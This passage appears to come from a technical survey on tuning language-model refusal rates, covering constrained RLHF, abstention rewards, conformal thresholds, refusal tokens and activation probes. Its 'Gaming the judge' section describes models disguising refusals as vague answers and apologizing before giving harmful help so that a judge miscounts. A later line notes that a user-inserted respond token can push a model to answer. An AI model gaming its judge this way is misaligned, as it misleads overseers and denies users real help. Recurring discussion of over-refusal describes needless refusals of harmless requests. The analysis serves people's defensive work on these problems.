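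Training towards a target rate may have side effects. In one experiment, 36% of an image model's wildlife pictures showed lions. After the model was trained towards equal shares of six animals, the share of lions fell to 22%, but about 8% of the pictures now showed an animal from outside the wildlife class, and some blended two animals. A developer who lowers the refusal rate should likewise check whether the model gives useful or confused answers to the prompts it used to refuse.

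These experiments are good evidence that a language model can learn a target rate, but the gender targets were easier to reach than a typical target for B. When about half the stories should have a female character, every batch of 64 contains plenty of stories with and without one. If a model refuses 0.5% of harmless requests, only 27% of batches of 64 such requests would contain a refusal.

### When the behaviour is rare

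Smith and colleagues simulated rare events with a small generative model that produced numbers, most in one cluster and a few in another. The goal was to halve the probability of the rare cluster, using batches of 100 samples. When that probability started at 1 in 100, both versions of CGM removed about 80% to 90% of the error. They removed about half at 1 in 1,000 and less at lower probabilities.

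If refusals behaved the same way, a developer trying to lower B from 1% to 0.5% would reach 0.55% to 0.6%, which might be good enough. A developer trying to lower it from 0.1% to 0.05% would reach about 0.075%, which is 50% more refusals than intended.

The cause is a shortage of examples, which gets worse as B falls. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, nine out of ten batches contain no rare event, and a batch without refusals provides no examples of responses to make less likely. Larger batches should help, as Smith and colleagues expect, but at B = 0.5% a batch needs about 2,000 responses to contain ten refusals, and the developer has to generate and judge them at every step.

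Raising the rate of a rare event was easier, probably because each success makes the event more common in the next batch. In another set of simulations, both versions could raise an event's rate from 1 in 1,000 to a target of 80%. The method may therefore be more reliable for getting a model to start refusing a new category of harmful request than for removing its last few refusals of harmless requests. When the rate started below 1 in 1,000, CGM-reward left the model unchanged, and the result of CGM-relax depended heavily on the random seed.

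Developers could avoid the shortage by training on probabilities instead of samples. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes models on synthetic prompts that call for random draws from a given distribution. One version trains on sampled outputs. The other trains on the correct probability of each possible next token, so every example contains the full target. This second version needs roughly a tenth as many updates. If the first token decides whether a response is a refusal, a developer could train that token's probability towards 0.5% in the same way. But this would set q for each request, so the developer would need a target for each request, not just an average.

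### A direct test on refusals

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) appears to be the closest test on refusals. It starts from a helpful model that also answers harmful requests, and trains a new model to stay close to the original on harmless requests. The constraints apply to each request separately. The probability of a given refusal text must be above one threshold if the request is harmful and below another if it is harmless.

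Hounie and colleagues object to average constraints because a model can meet them while failing badly on some requests. Under an average constraint, training puts the same weight on every request. Their method gives each training request its own weight, which grows as long as the model violates that request's limit.

Some limits may be impossible to meet, for instance because a request is mislabeled, so the method can loosen the limit for individual requests. Loosening a limit adds a penalty that rises with the square of the amount, and the developer sets the penalty's weight. In tests on safety, the use of software tools and ranking search results, the method reduced the worst violations while largely preserving performance.

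A limit on each request is stricter than a target for B. In the three-group example, limiting refusals to 1% on every harmless request would lower the sensitive group's refusal rate from 30% to 1%, and B would be 1%. The average KL divergence would be about 0.025. A constraint on B alone could reach the same 1% with a divergence of about 0.014, because it would leave the sensitive group at 9.5% and lower the ordinary group to 0.25%. With the stricter limit, the model would refuse users with sensitive questions much less often, which may justify the larger change to the model.

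These constraints also apply to one specific refusal text, not to refusals in general. A model that gives that text at least 95% of the time refuses at least 95% of the time. Keeping the text below 1% doesn't limit the overall refusal rate in the same way, because the model could still decline often in other words. The experiment is therefore better evidence for setting a minimum H than for capping B.

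### A version for refusals

None of this work trains a model towards chosen values of B and H as averages over requests. The procedure proposed here adapts CGM-relax to do this, but nobody has shown how accurately it would work.

1. Collect a set of harmless requests and a set of harmful ones, with weights that match real traffic. Keep part of each set for the final measurement.
2. Freeze a copy of the current model as the reference, and measure its B and H.
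3. At each step, sample responses from the model in training to a batch from each set, and have the judge label them.
4. Calculate the loss as (B − t₁)²/t₁² + (H − t₂)²/(1 − t₂)² + λ KL, where t₁ and t₂ are the targets and each squared gap has its bias correction.
5. Update the model using the gradients described above, and repeat until the rates stop changing.
6. Train with several values of λ, and keep the largest one that meets both targets on the unused requests.

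The divisions in step 4 put the two gaps on a comparable scale. With targets of 1% and 95%, a B of 2% and an H of 90% would each add 1 to the loss. Without them, the gap in H would count 25 times as much as the gap in B. The divisions also make λ easier to choose. For a 1% target, a λ of 1 in this loss has the same effect as a λ of 0.0001 in the table above.

Sampling sensitive requests more often than they occur in traffic eases the shortage of refusals. In the three-group example, 500 harmless requests drawn in proportion to traffic would produce about six refusals once the model is near its target. Drawing half of them from the sensitive group would produce about 27. The refusals from each group then have to count in proportion to the group's real share of traffic, or the model will end up with the wrong B.

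The squared penalties push B and H toward exact targets, although developers usually want B below one figure and H above another. A model with a B of 0.3% and a target of 1% would learn to refuse more harmless requests. If the starting model already does better than a target, the developer should use its current rate as the target, so that training holds the rate steady. The judge's mistakes also affect the loss, so the developer has to convert each target to the rate that the judge's labels would give.

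The main advantage of this procedure over searching for the right mix of supervised examples is that B and H have separate terms in the loss, whereas changing the share of refusals in a training set moves both in the same direction. The procedure doesn't necessarily take less compute, because each value of λ needs its own run, and every run has to generate and judge new responses throughout.

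## Reinforcement learning with refusal limits and payoffs

A developer who already trains a model with reinforcement learning can keep the existing reward and add limits on refusals. Training then maximizes the reward while keeping the benign refusal rate, B, at or below a cap and the harmful-request refusal rate, H, at or above a floor. An algorithm enforces each limit by adding a penalty to the reward and raising or lowering that penalty until the measured rates comply. Refusals suit this method because a judge can count them, but the closest published experiments limit a learned harm score instead.

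### A price that adjusts itself

The objective is to

maximise (average reward − β × KL divergence), subject to B ≤ b and H ≥ h,

where b is the cap and h is the floor. The standard technique, the Lagrangian method, replaces the two limits with prices called multipliers. Refusing a harmless request costs λ₁ units of reward, and refusing a harmful one earns λ₂. (This assumes that the developer averages rewards separately for each class of request.) After each round of training, the developer measures both rates and updates the prices:

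new λ₁ = max(0, λ₁ + s(B − b))

new λ₂ = max(0, λ₂ + s(h − H))

Here s is the step size. If the cap on B is 1%, the model refuses 3% of harmless requests, s is 10 and λ₁ is 0.5, then the new multiplier is 0.5 + 10 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.7. The penalty for refusing a harmless request is therefore 40% larger in the next round. Once B falls below the cap, the multiplier falls too. When the multiplier reaches zero, the cap has no effect, so training doesn't push B back up towards the cap, as a squared penalty would.

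*LACONIC* (2026) applies this method to the average length of responses, which a program can also count directly. It calculates the gap by dividing the measured value by the limit and subtracting 1, so a B of 3% with a cap of 1% would give a gap of 2. This makes it easier to use the same step size for caps of 1% and 0.1%. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which trains models that handle images as well as text, updates the logarithm of the multiplier by s × λ × gap, which keeps the multiplier positive. In the example above, the multiplier would rise from 0.5 to 0.55. But a multiplier that had fallen to 0.01 would rise only to 0.01002, so the model could exceed its cap for a long time.

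### Why a fixed penalty is harder to choose

The developer could instead keep the penalty for refusing a harmless request fixed at w throughout training. At the optimum, this lowers the log-odds of refusal by w/β. The developer has to guess the size of this exponential tilt.

Suppose β = 0.05 and a model would refuse each harmless request with probability 3% without the penalty. A penalty of 0.1 shifts the log-odds of refusal by −2 and lowers B to about 0.4%. A penalty of about 0.056 would lower B to 1%.

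A second model might also have a B of 3%, but refuse 3% of harmless requests almost every time (q = 99%) and never refuse the rest. A penalty of 0.056 would lower its B only to 2.9%, and reaching 1% would require a penalty of about 0.26. The right penalty also changes with β and with the reward model, so the developer has to search for it again for each new model. The multiplier update automates that search. For the first model, with the multiplier starting at zero and a step size of 5, successive updates would give a B of 0.4%, 0.7%, 0.96% and 1.0%, and the multiplier would end at 0.056.

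*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is above its limit. The objective is the reward minus λ × max(0, average cost − limit). With B in place of the average cost, any λ above 0.056 would bring the first model to exactly 1%, because going lower would not reduce the penalty further. The developer therefore only needs to choose a large enough λ.

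A theorem by Pandit and colleagues gives the penalty weight λ needed to keep B within a given tolerance of its cap. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and B may exceed the cap by at most 0.1 percentage points, a λ of 1,000 is enough (2,000 if rewards can be as low as −1). In their experiments, they use a moderate value that they don't derive from the theorem. A penalty this large could also be unstable for refusals, because it switches on and off as the measured B crosses the cap. With 500 harmless requests per batch and a true B of 1%, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points, so many of the switches would be due to chance.

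### What Safe RLHF and its successors limit

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced the multiplier method to language models in *Safe RLHF*. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each one as harmful or harmless using 14 categories of harm. A reward model learned to score helpfulness, and a cost model learned to give positive scores to harmful responses and negative scores to harmless ones. The researchers wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they limited the average cost.

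Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds. Harmful responses to their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the model more helpful. They compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but made the other worse. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the multiplier. This is good evidence for adjusting the weight during training, as the multiplier does.

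However, limiting the average cost does not directly limit how often responses are harmful. Nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of +18 average zero, which meets the limit even though one response in ten is harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method, RAD, that constrains the distribution of costs instead of the average. Neither kind of limit prevents over-refusal, because the cost model scores refusing a harmless question as harmless. Only the helpfulness reward discourages it.

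The cost model can also rate refusals as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model gave a refusal a score of 0.70, which counts as unsafe. The prompt was about obtaining sensitive information from government databases, and the refusal called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". They attribute the error to the model's sensitivity to alarming words and the way it learns from comparisons. When annotators compare two harmless responses, training raises the cost of the less safe one. Five responses to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels of harmful or harmless, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels.

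Their own cost model, which learns only from labels, scored the same refusal 0.35, or safe. But Dai and colleagues had found that a plain safety classifier, used as the cost, improved harmlessness much less than their combined model did. The two groups disagree about the best way to measure harm. The choice is simpler for a refusal rate, since the judge has to label each response anyway.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) adds a test at the end of training. Its method, HC-RLHF, trains the model under a stricter limit on average cost than the real one, then uses prompts held out from training to calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost. If the bound is above the real limit, the method returns no model. The probability that it returns a model whose average cost is over the limit is at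 most δ, which the developer chooses.

In 30 trials with δ = 10%, the method never returned an unsafe model. By the rule of three, this shows only that the failure rate is below about 10%, which the theory already guaranteed. Chittepu and colleagues also warn that the guarantee can weaken after release if users' prompts change, for instance if people rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

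The limit is also hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the labels that set the zero point of Safe RLHF's cost model. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* points out that comparisons can't determine this point, because they reveal only the differences between scores. A cost below zero therefore has no definite meaning in the HC-RLHF experiments. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) has a similar difficulty. It sets the cost limit to 1.495 because that value gave a good balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, which amounts to tuning the limit much as others tune a penalty.

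HC-RLHF's final test is more useful for refusals than for harm scores because a refusal rate has a natural zero. If the cap on B is 1% and the developer wants 95% confidence, a model should pass only if it refuses at most about 20 of 3,000 held-out harmless requests. A model with a true B of 0.5% would pass about 92% of the time.

*Offline Constrained RLHF* searches for a single multiplier using a fixed list of responses, without updating a language model. Its experiment used two existing responses per prompt and required the average helpfulness score to cover 70% of the possible improvement. On the training data, the shortfall from that requirement fell from 0.2394 to 0.0006. This shows that the search works on learned scores for two candidates, but not that it would work for training a model that can write any response.

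The methods offer different guarantees, and each limits the average of a learned score:

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | None; the evidence is experimental | None stated for a guarantee |
| Pandit and colleagues | The average exceeds the limit by no more than a chosen tolerance | Training reaches the optimum; the penalty is large enough for the tolerance |
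| Chittepu and colleagues | The chance of returning a model over the limit is at most δ | Independent test prompts; an approximately normal average; the same mix of prompts after release |
| *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* | With high probability, a small shortfall; a cautious version has none | Finite lists of prompts and responses; scores linear in known features; exact averages |
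| Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* | The final model approaches the optimum, or its neighbourhood if the model is a neural network | Some model meets every limit with room to spare; bounded scores; every response possible at the start |

None of these guarantees covers how accurately the score reflects real harm. If a method limited B instead, the corresponding uncertainty would be the judge's error rate, which people can measure by labelling responses.

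### Multipliers that don't settle

A multiplier that works with one step size can fail with another. In the earlier example, where β = 0.05 and B starts at 3%, a step size of 5 brings B to 1% after a few updates. With a step size of 20, the first update raises the multiplier to 0.4 and B falls to 0.001%. The multiplier then drops, and B goes to 0.06%, 2.4%, 0.01%, 0.5% and back to 3%, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The final model's refusal rate therefore depends on when the developer stops training.

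This calculation assumes that the model adapts fully between updates and that the developer measures B exactly. Real training usually changes the multiplier while the model is still adapting, and this lag can also cause oscillation. Measuring B on a batch of 500 requests adds noise. At a step size of 5, an error of one standard error would move the log-odds by 0.44. *Safe RLHF-V* uses a moving average of the cost, which reduces the noise but makes the multiplier react later.

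A small step avoids overshooting but takes longer. The theory in *Offline Constrained RLHF* would give a step size of 4β, or 0.2, for a constraint on refusals in this example. With that step size, B would take about 50 updates to fall from 3% to 1.1%.

Li and colleagues explain that the standard guarantees don't solve the problem because they apply to the average of all versions produced during training, which approaches the optimum, while the developer releases only the last version. Pandit and colleagues add that averaging the parameters of a large model isn't a practical solution.

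Li and colleagues address this by anticipating the next change. In their experiments, they replace the current gap, g, with 2g minus the previous gap. Suppose the cap is 1% and B has fallen from 4% at the last update to 3% now. The gap has shrunk from 3 percentage points to 2, so the update uses 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 percentage point. Applied directly to the earlier multiplier of 0.5, this raises it to 0.6 instead of 0.7.

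They illustrated the difference with a model that has only two responses. One earns a reward of 1, but the model may give it at most 30% of the time. Ordinary updates failed to settle, while the anticipating version reached the optimum. They then tested both on a 7-billion-parameter language model with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models, and the anticipating version again did better. But they deliberately chose step sizes that would make ordinary updates unstable, so the test gives little evidence of how much anticipation helps when step sizes are well chosen.

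Hounie and colleagues tried a different remedy, adding a squared term to the multiplier method. They tested several step sizes, and at the best setting for each version, the average violation among the worst cases was 2.50 with the term and 3.54 without it. The squared term also made the result less sensitive to the step size.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) used a multiplier with a violation budget of 0.01 to train controllers for simulated physical systems, and the final versions did much worse than the best saved ones. For a pendulum, the best saved version had a hard violation rate of 7.95%, while the final versions averaged 43.49% and varied widely between seeds. For a quadrotor drone, the corresponding rates were 35.40% and 59.35%. Language models may behave differently, but a developer should still save many versions, choose one that meets the limits on B and H, and then measure it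 again on unused requests.

### Payoffs for admitting ignorance

When a model may not know the answer, the developer can put the price on mistakes instead of refusals. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model is right with probability c, the expected reward for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when c is greater than t. Kalai and colleagues proposed scoring language models this way in 2025. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3. A model that is right 80% of the time gains 0.2 on average by answering, and one that is right 70% of the time loses 0.2.

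This rule determines which questions the model should answer, but the refusal rate depends on the model's accuracy. Take 1,000 questions, of which the model can answer 600 with 95% accuracy, 200 with 80% and 200 with 40%. At t = 0.75 it should decline the last 200, a refusal rate of 20%. At t = 0.9 it should decline the last 400, a rate of 40%. No value of t gives 30% unless the model can divide these groups further. If a later version answers the hardest 200 with 80% accuracy, its refusal rate at t = 0.75 falls to zero, although the payoffs haven't changed.

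*TruthRL* (2025) compares two reward schemes. With a binary reward, wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. With a ternary reward, a wrong answer still earns −1 but an abstention earns 0. If a correct answer earns 1, this matches the rule above with t = 0.5. During training with the ternary reward, the model abstained more often on one group of questions and less often on another. *TIAR* (2026) attributes a 19.1% reduction in hallucination rates to ternary rewards, but this figure doesn't measure how often the model abstained.

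TruthRL uses GRPO, which samples several responses to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. Many versions of GRPO also divide the difference by the group's standard deviation, so the choice of t has no effect in groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. For example, in a group with three wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention scores 1.73 standard deviations above average and each wrong answer scores 0.58 below, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 3.

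*KARL* (2026) reports that such groups dominate the part of training that teaches abstention. Because an abstention always earns more than a wrong answer in them, a model trained with fixed ternary rewards can start abstaining too much early in training. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and that group provides no further training signal. *KARL* describes this collapse as irreversible. TIAR is designed to avoid setting the reward for abstaining by hand, and adapts its training signal to the difficulty of each question.

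Comparing responses within groups also makes a cap on B harder to enforce. If the model refuses a harmless request 1% of the time, a group of eight responses has an 8% chance of containing a refusal. In the other 92% of groups, a penalty on refusals doesn't change how the responses compare. Oversampling sensitive requests, as in the procedure adapted from CGM-relax, would help with this too.

### Rewards for the content of the answer

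Developers can also reward what a response contains. In OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, a language model checks responses against written rules, such as that a refusal should include a short apology and should not judge the user. Chittepu and colleagues classify this as a method that combines two reward models heuristically. As with a fixed penalty, the refusal rate depends on the balance between the two scores.

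OpenAI's safe-completions training, introduced in 2025, rewards a response for helping as much as the safety policy allows, whether or not it declines part of the request. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions might receive general safety information instead of only an apology.

This changes what H measures. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and gives harmful help with the other five. After training on content, it refuses 60, gives safe general information for 38 and gives harmful help with two. H has fallen from 95% to 60%, but the new version is safer and probably more useful. A 95% floor on H would push the model back towards refusing. With this kind of training, the developer should cap the share of harmful responses and report H separately.

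Rewards for harmless requests need to measure usefulness as well as safety. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) scores each response for safety, utility and honesty. Its reward for harmless requests uses a minimum, so a high safety score can't make up for an unhelpful answer. If the reward were the average of the three scores, a polite refusal that scored 1 for safety, 1 for honesty and 0.1 for utility would receive 0.7. The method also applies the KL penalty only to harmless requests, which should help keep B near its starting value.

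*SAVeR²* (2026) trains models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, it rewards the model for judging the request to be safe and then answering it. It also rewards agreement between the reasoning and the final answer, which could reduce refusals that contradict the model's own reasoning. The reward doesn't include a target for B.

### Gaming the judge

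A penalty on refusals applies only to those the judge detects. Suppose that a model refuses 3% of harmless requests, and the judge detects refusals on 2.5% and misses indirect ones on 0.5%. If training lowers the detected rate to 1% and the missed refusals remain, the true B is about 1.5%. The judge's sensitivity has fallen from 83% to 67% because training removed only refusals it could detect. A developer who corrects the measured rate with the old sensitivity will estimate a B of 1.2%. If the detected rate were capped at 0.1%, the judge would detect only about one refusal in six.

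The model may also learn new kinds of responses that the judge misclassifies. It can begin with "Certainly" and then give vague advice, or answer an easier question than the one the user asked. The judge counts these responses as compliance, so B falls while users still don't get what they asked for. On harmful requests, the model can raise the measured H by apologizing before it gives a full answer.

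Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured a related weakness in learned reward models. The reward model matched a stronger model's preferences, which were treated as correct, in 75.91% of comparisons when the responses resembled its training data, but in only 58.10% when they didn't. Guessing would give 50%. The unfamiliar responses also became more common as training continued. The experiment didn't involve refusals, but a learned refusal judge could lose accuracy in the same way.

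The developer can discourage evasive answers to harmless requests by penalising them as much as refusals, provided the judge can recognise them. People should also label samples from the current model several times during training, including responses that the judge rated as helpful. The final measurement needs a different judge or human labels, because the model has been learning throughout training what the first judge misses.

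## Setting the rate after training with thresholds

A developer can change how often a trained model refuses by giving each request a refusal score and refusing every request that scores above a cut-off. The score might be the probability the model assigns to refusing, or a classifier's estimate that the request is harmful. Raising the cut-off lowers both the benign refusal rate, B, and the harmful-request refusal rate, H. A simple rule for setting the cut-off can keep B under a cap on average, but H then depends on how well the score separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

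### Choosing the cut-off

The developer needs a calibration set of harmless requests that the scorer was not trained on. A scorer tends to give unusually low scores to harmless requests from its training set, so using those requests would make the cut-off too low and push B above the cap. The developer scores every request in the calibration set. With 999 scores and a 1% cap on B, the cut-off is the 990th smallest score, and the system refuses any request that scores higher.

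This works because a new harmless request from the same distribution as the 999 is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the scores are ranked together. The system refuses it only if its score exceeds the cut-off, the 990th smallest calibration score, which puts it in one of the top ten places. The chance of that is 10/1,000, or 1%. Ties can only lower this chance, because the system doesn't refuse a request that scores exactly the cut-off.

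For n calibration scores and a cap of c, the cut-off is the kth smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − c), rounded up.

If k is larger than n, the calibration set is too small for the cap. A 1% cap needs at least 99 harmless requests, and a 0.1% cap needs at least 999. This method, which statisticians call split conformal calibration, makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

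The 1% is an average over all possible calibration sets. Some sets contain too few high-scoring requests by chance, which makes the cut-off too low. With 999 scores, the true B will be between about 0.5% and 1.6% for 90% of calibration sets, and it will exceed 1% for about 46% of them. A developer who wants at least 95% confidence that B is no higher than 1% can use the 995th smallest score instead, which lowers the expected B to 0.5% and also lowers H somewhat. Collecting 9,999 scores and using the 9,900th smallest as the cut-off narrows the 90% range to between 0.84% and 1.17%.

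### What the rule leaves open

The cap applies to the average refusal rate across all harmless requests, so one group of requests can have a much higher rate. Suppose security questions make up 2% of harmless traffic and the system refuses 40% of them, but only 0.2% of everything else. B is still just under 1%. A developer can calibrate a separate cut-off for security questions, but needs enough examples of them and a way to recognise them when they arrive.

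The rule also fails when traffic changes, for instance when security questions become more common, so the developer still has to monitor the rate after release.

The rule does not control H, because the developer chooses the cut-off from harmless scores alone. If the scores were random, B would still be 1%, but so would H. To set a floor on H, the developer chooses the cut-off from harmful scores instead. With 99 harmful scores and a floor of 95%, the cut-off is the fifth smallest score, and the system refuses every request that scores at or above it. A new harmful request scores below the cut-off at most 5% of the time on average.

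Comparing the two cut-offs shows whether the targets are compatible. If the cap on B requires a cut-off of at least 0.62 and the floor on H allows one of up to 0.70, any cut-off from 0.62 to 0.70 meets both targets. If the floor on H instead requires a cut-off of 0.40 or lower, no cut-off meets both, and the developer has to relax a target or find a better score.

The rule counts only the refusals that the cut-off causes. If the model also declines some low-scoring requests by itself, those refusals are in addition to the 1%.

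### Refusal tokens

Jain and colleagues (first version December 2024) get the score from the model itself. They trained Llama 3 8B on ordinary instructions and the refusals and contrast examples in CoCoNot. They put a special "refuse" token at the start of every refusal and a "respond" token at the start of every other response. After training, the model predicts one of these tokens before it writes anything else.

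The score is the probability of the refuse token. If it is above a threshold T, the software starts the response with the refuse token, and the model usually then writes a refusal. Under ordinary sampling, a request with a refuse probability of 0.15 would get the refuse token 15% of the time. With T = 0.1 it always gets the token, and with T = 0.2 it never does.

A second version has five refuse tokens, one for each of CoCoNot's categories, so developers can adjust the categories separately. The researchers set T = 0.1 for the two categories that their models refused least often, humanizing and indeterminate. In the table, F1 combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of requests needing refusal that the model refused.

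| Setting | F1 | Humanizing, refused | Indeterminate, refused | Harmless contrast requests, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category tokens, no threshold | 0.935 | 85.2% | 85.6% | 11.6% |
| Category tokens, T = 0.1 for two categories | 0.946 | 90.1% | 93.6% | 11.9% |
| Single refuse token, no threshold | 0.940 | 87.8% | 85.8% | 13.3% |
| Single refuse token, T = 0.1 | 0.938 | 93.8% | 88.5% | 22.8% |

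The category thresholds produced many more correct refusals and only about one more needless refusal among the 379 contrast requests. A single threshold of 0.1 for all categories added about 36 needless refusals. The paper describes this as a doubling, but the same model already refused 13.3% of contrast requests without a threshold, so the increase was about 70%.

F1 falls only from 0.940 to 0.938 despite that increase. Most of the test requests call for a refusal, whereas nearly all real requests are harmless, so a developer who picks T by maximising F1 on this test will accept far more needless refusals than users would. It is better to choose T from the harmless scores with the rule above.

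The gain from category thresholds is also less certain than it looks, because Jain and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same test requests they used to measure it, which favours the chosen settings. They also tried applying a single threshold to the sum of the five category probabilities, and with that threshold at 0.6, F1 again reached 0.946. A higher F1 therefore doesn't require separate thresholds, and the main argument for category tokens is that they let a developer choose which refusals to change.

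Blocking one category's token usually reduced refusals in that category and changed the others little. Humanizing requests were the exception because many of them also fit other categories. For example, the model could refuse a request for stock tips because it has no live prices or because financial advice is risky, so with one token blocked it could still refuse using another category's token.

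Developers can also add a constant to the refuse token's score before the software converts scores to probabilities. This is the exponential tilt again, since it shifts the token's log-odds. Jain and colleagues added 4 for the same two categories and reached an F1 of 0.943. Adding 4 multiplies the odds by about 55, which would raise the token's probability from 2% to 53%.

### Where the token and the answer disagree

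The refuse token makes a refusal likely but doesn't guarantee one. In a test with a single refuse token, the judge's label didn't match the token in 75 of 1,371 cases, or 5.5%. The model answered after the refuse token in 29 cases, many of them humanizing requests where it said it had no opinions and then gave a useful summary. After the respond token, it refused in 46 of 323 cases.

Those 46 refusals matter more for B because no threshold can remove them. On XSTest, the over-refusal test, switching off the refuse token cut full refusals from 16.4% to 5.6% on safe prompts and from 90.5% to 63.5% on unsafe ones. The model had evidently learned to refuse many requests whichever token came first. In a separate experiment on questions about dates and recent events, the false positive rate was at least about 35% at every threshold, which Jain and colleagues attribute to refusals the model learned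 from its ordinary instruction data. A developer therefore has to measure B on the finished responses as well as on the tokens.

The experiment on dates also shows that a refuse token can't prevent the effects of one-sided training data. The experiment trained models to refuse questions that depend on current information, such as last month's unemployment rate. With about 2,000 of these refusals in the training set and no contrast examples, refusals of ordinary trivia questions rose from about 0% to about 15%, and refusals in CoCoNot's other categories rose from about 40% to about 50%. As few as 200 refusals caused some increase. The refuse token limited the increase when the training set had few refusals, but helped less as their number grew. Adding one answered question about a dated event for every refusal prevented the increase.

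The refusals also had to be in the supervised fine-tuning data. Before any were added, the model refused 12.1% of the time-dependent questions. Adding about 2,000 refusals to the supervised examples raised this to 66.8%, while adding about 2,000 to the DPO data raised it only to 21.6%. The two datasets differ in size and format, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the objectives, but a developer planning to use refusal tokens should train the model on them in the supervised stage.

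Jain and colleagues also checked whether the refuse probability was accurate as a probability. They used expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, and then applied temperature scaling, which here halves the log-odds:

| Comparison | Error before scaling | Error after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted and actual frequency of the refuse token | 0.12 | 0.11 |
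| Predicted and actual frequency of refusals | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Refusals, adjusted for the model's highest and lowest rates | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Scaling makes the probabilities more accurate, but it doesn't improve the choice between B and H. If the refuse and respond tokens share nearly all the probability, halving the log-odds leaves the requests in the same order, so a threshold of 0.1 before scaling refuses the same requests as a threshold of 0.25 afterwards. Accurate probabilities matter to a developer who wants to use the cost rule, and an average error of 0.23 is far too large for a threshold of 0.02.

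Training with the tokens can improve refusals even without a threshold. For Llama 3, adding a single refuse token raised F1 from 0.918 to 0.940 and lowered refusals of contrast requests from 18.2% to 13.3%. The model also became more consistent, giving the same type of response in all five attempts for 87% of requests, up from 81%. But on Mistral, another open model, refusals of contrast requests rose from 12.1% to 14.5%.

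The tokens also create a security problem. A user who inserts the respond token at the start of a response can make the model more likely to answer, so the service has to remove these tokens from user input.

### Checking the draft before acting

Several later systems get the score from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, so the model doesn't need special tokens. One of them, RISA (Chang et al., September 2026), lets the model write its normal response first and changes that response only if the score clearly contradicts it.

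RISA uses fixed rules to score requests that match an obvious pattern, giving 0.05 for a harmless context and 0.95 for a clear reason to refuse. It scores the rest with a linear probe on the model's final-layer activations. If no rule matches and the activations differ too much from the probe's training data, RISA keeps the original response. Otherwise it compares the score with two thresholds. If the model answered and the score is at or above the upper threshold, RISA replaces the answer with a standard refusal. If the model refused and the score is at or below the lower one, RISA asks the model to try again with extra instructions. In all other cases, RISA keeps the original response.

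Checking the draft answer first avoids some needless refusals. In one comparison, a method that alters the model's activations on every request turned a good answer about blowing up a balloon into a refusal.

Chang and colleagues set both thresholds with the rule described above, allowing a 5% error rate for each. They did this separately for each of three small models, because the same score can mean different things in different models. A score of 0.65 is enough to make RISA override an answer from Qwen2.5-3B, but not one from Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen3-4B:

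| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper thresholds | 0.39, 0.63 | 0.57, 0.69 | 0.57, 0.70 |
| HarmBench (harmful), refused before and after | 68%, 90% | 67%, 98% | 77%, 95% |
| Do-Not-Answer (harmful), refused before and after | 63%, 86% | 50%, 94% | 55%, 92% |
| OR-Bench (harmless), refused before and after | 26%, 24% | 4%, 8% | 55%, 46% |
| XSTest safe prompts, refused before and after | 12%, 15% | 4%, 14% | 7%, 13% |

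RISA raised H considerably on every test of harmful prompts, but its effect on B was mixed. Only two of the changes on harmless prompts were statistically significant: Qwen3-4B improved on OR-Bench, and Llama got worse on XSTest.

This is partly because enforcing a refusal is easier than undoing one. A standard refusal always works when RISA uses it, but a model may refuse again when it retries. RISA also missed many needless refusals, retrying only 42% to 79% of them on OR-Bench and at most 30% on XSTest. If a system retries 60% of needless refusals and half of the retries produce an answer, it corrects only 30% of those refusals.

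These results also show how much the cut-off rule depends on the calibration set, which contained only 75 harmless and 100 harmful prompts. If all 75 received a score, the rule limits the error rate on harmless prompts to 3/76, or 3.9%, averaged over calibration sets, but the true rate for a single set could easily be from 1% to 8%. At a common cut-off of 0.70, which is at or above all three upper thresholds, the probes flagged 7% to 10% of the harmless test prompts. Either the calibration prompts were unrepresentative by chance, or the test prompts were harder.

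The error rate was much lower on easier requests. When Chang and colleagues ran RISA on 3,153 science and mathematics exam questions, it replaced 47 answers from Qwen2.5-3B with refusals (1.5%), 5 from Llama (0.2%) and 2 from Qwen3-4B (0.1%). In a second test, on 1,319 school mathematics problems, it changed no answers.

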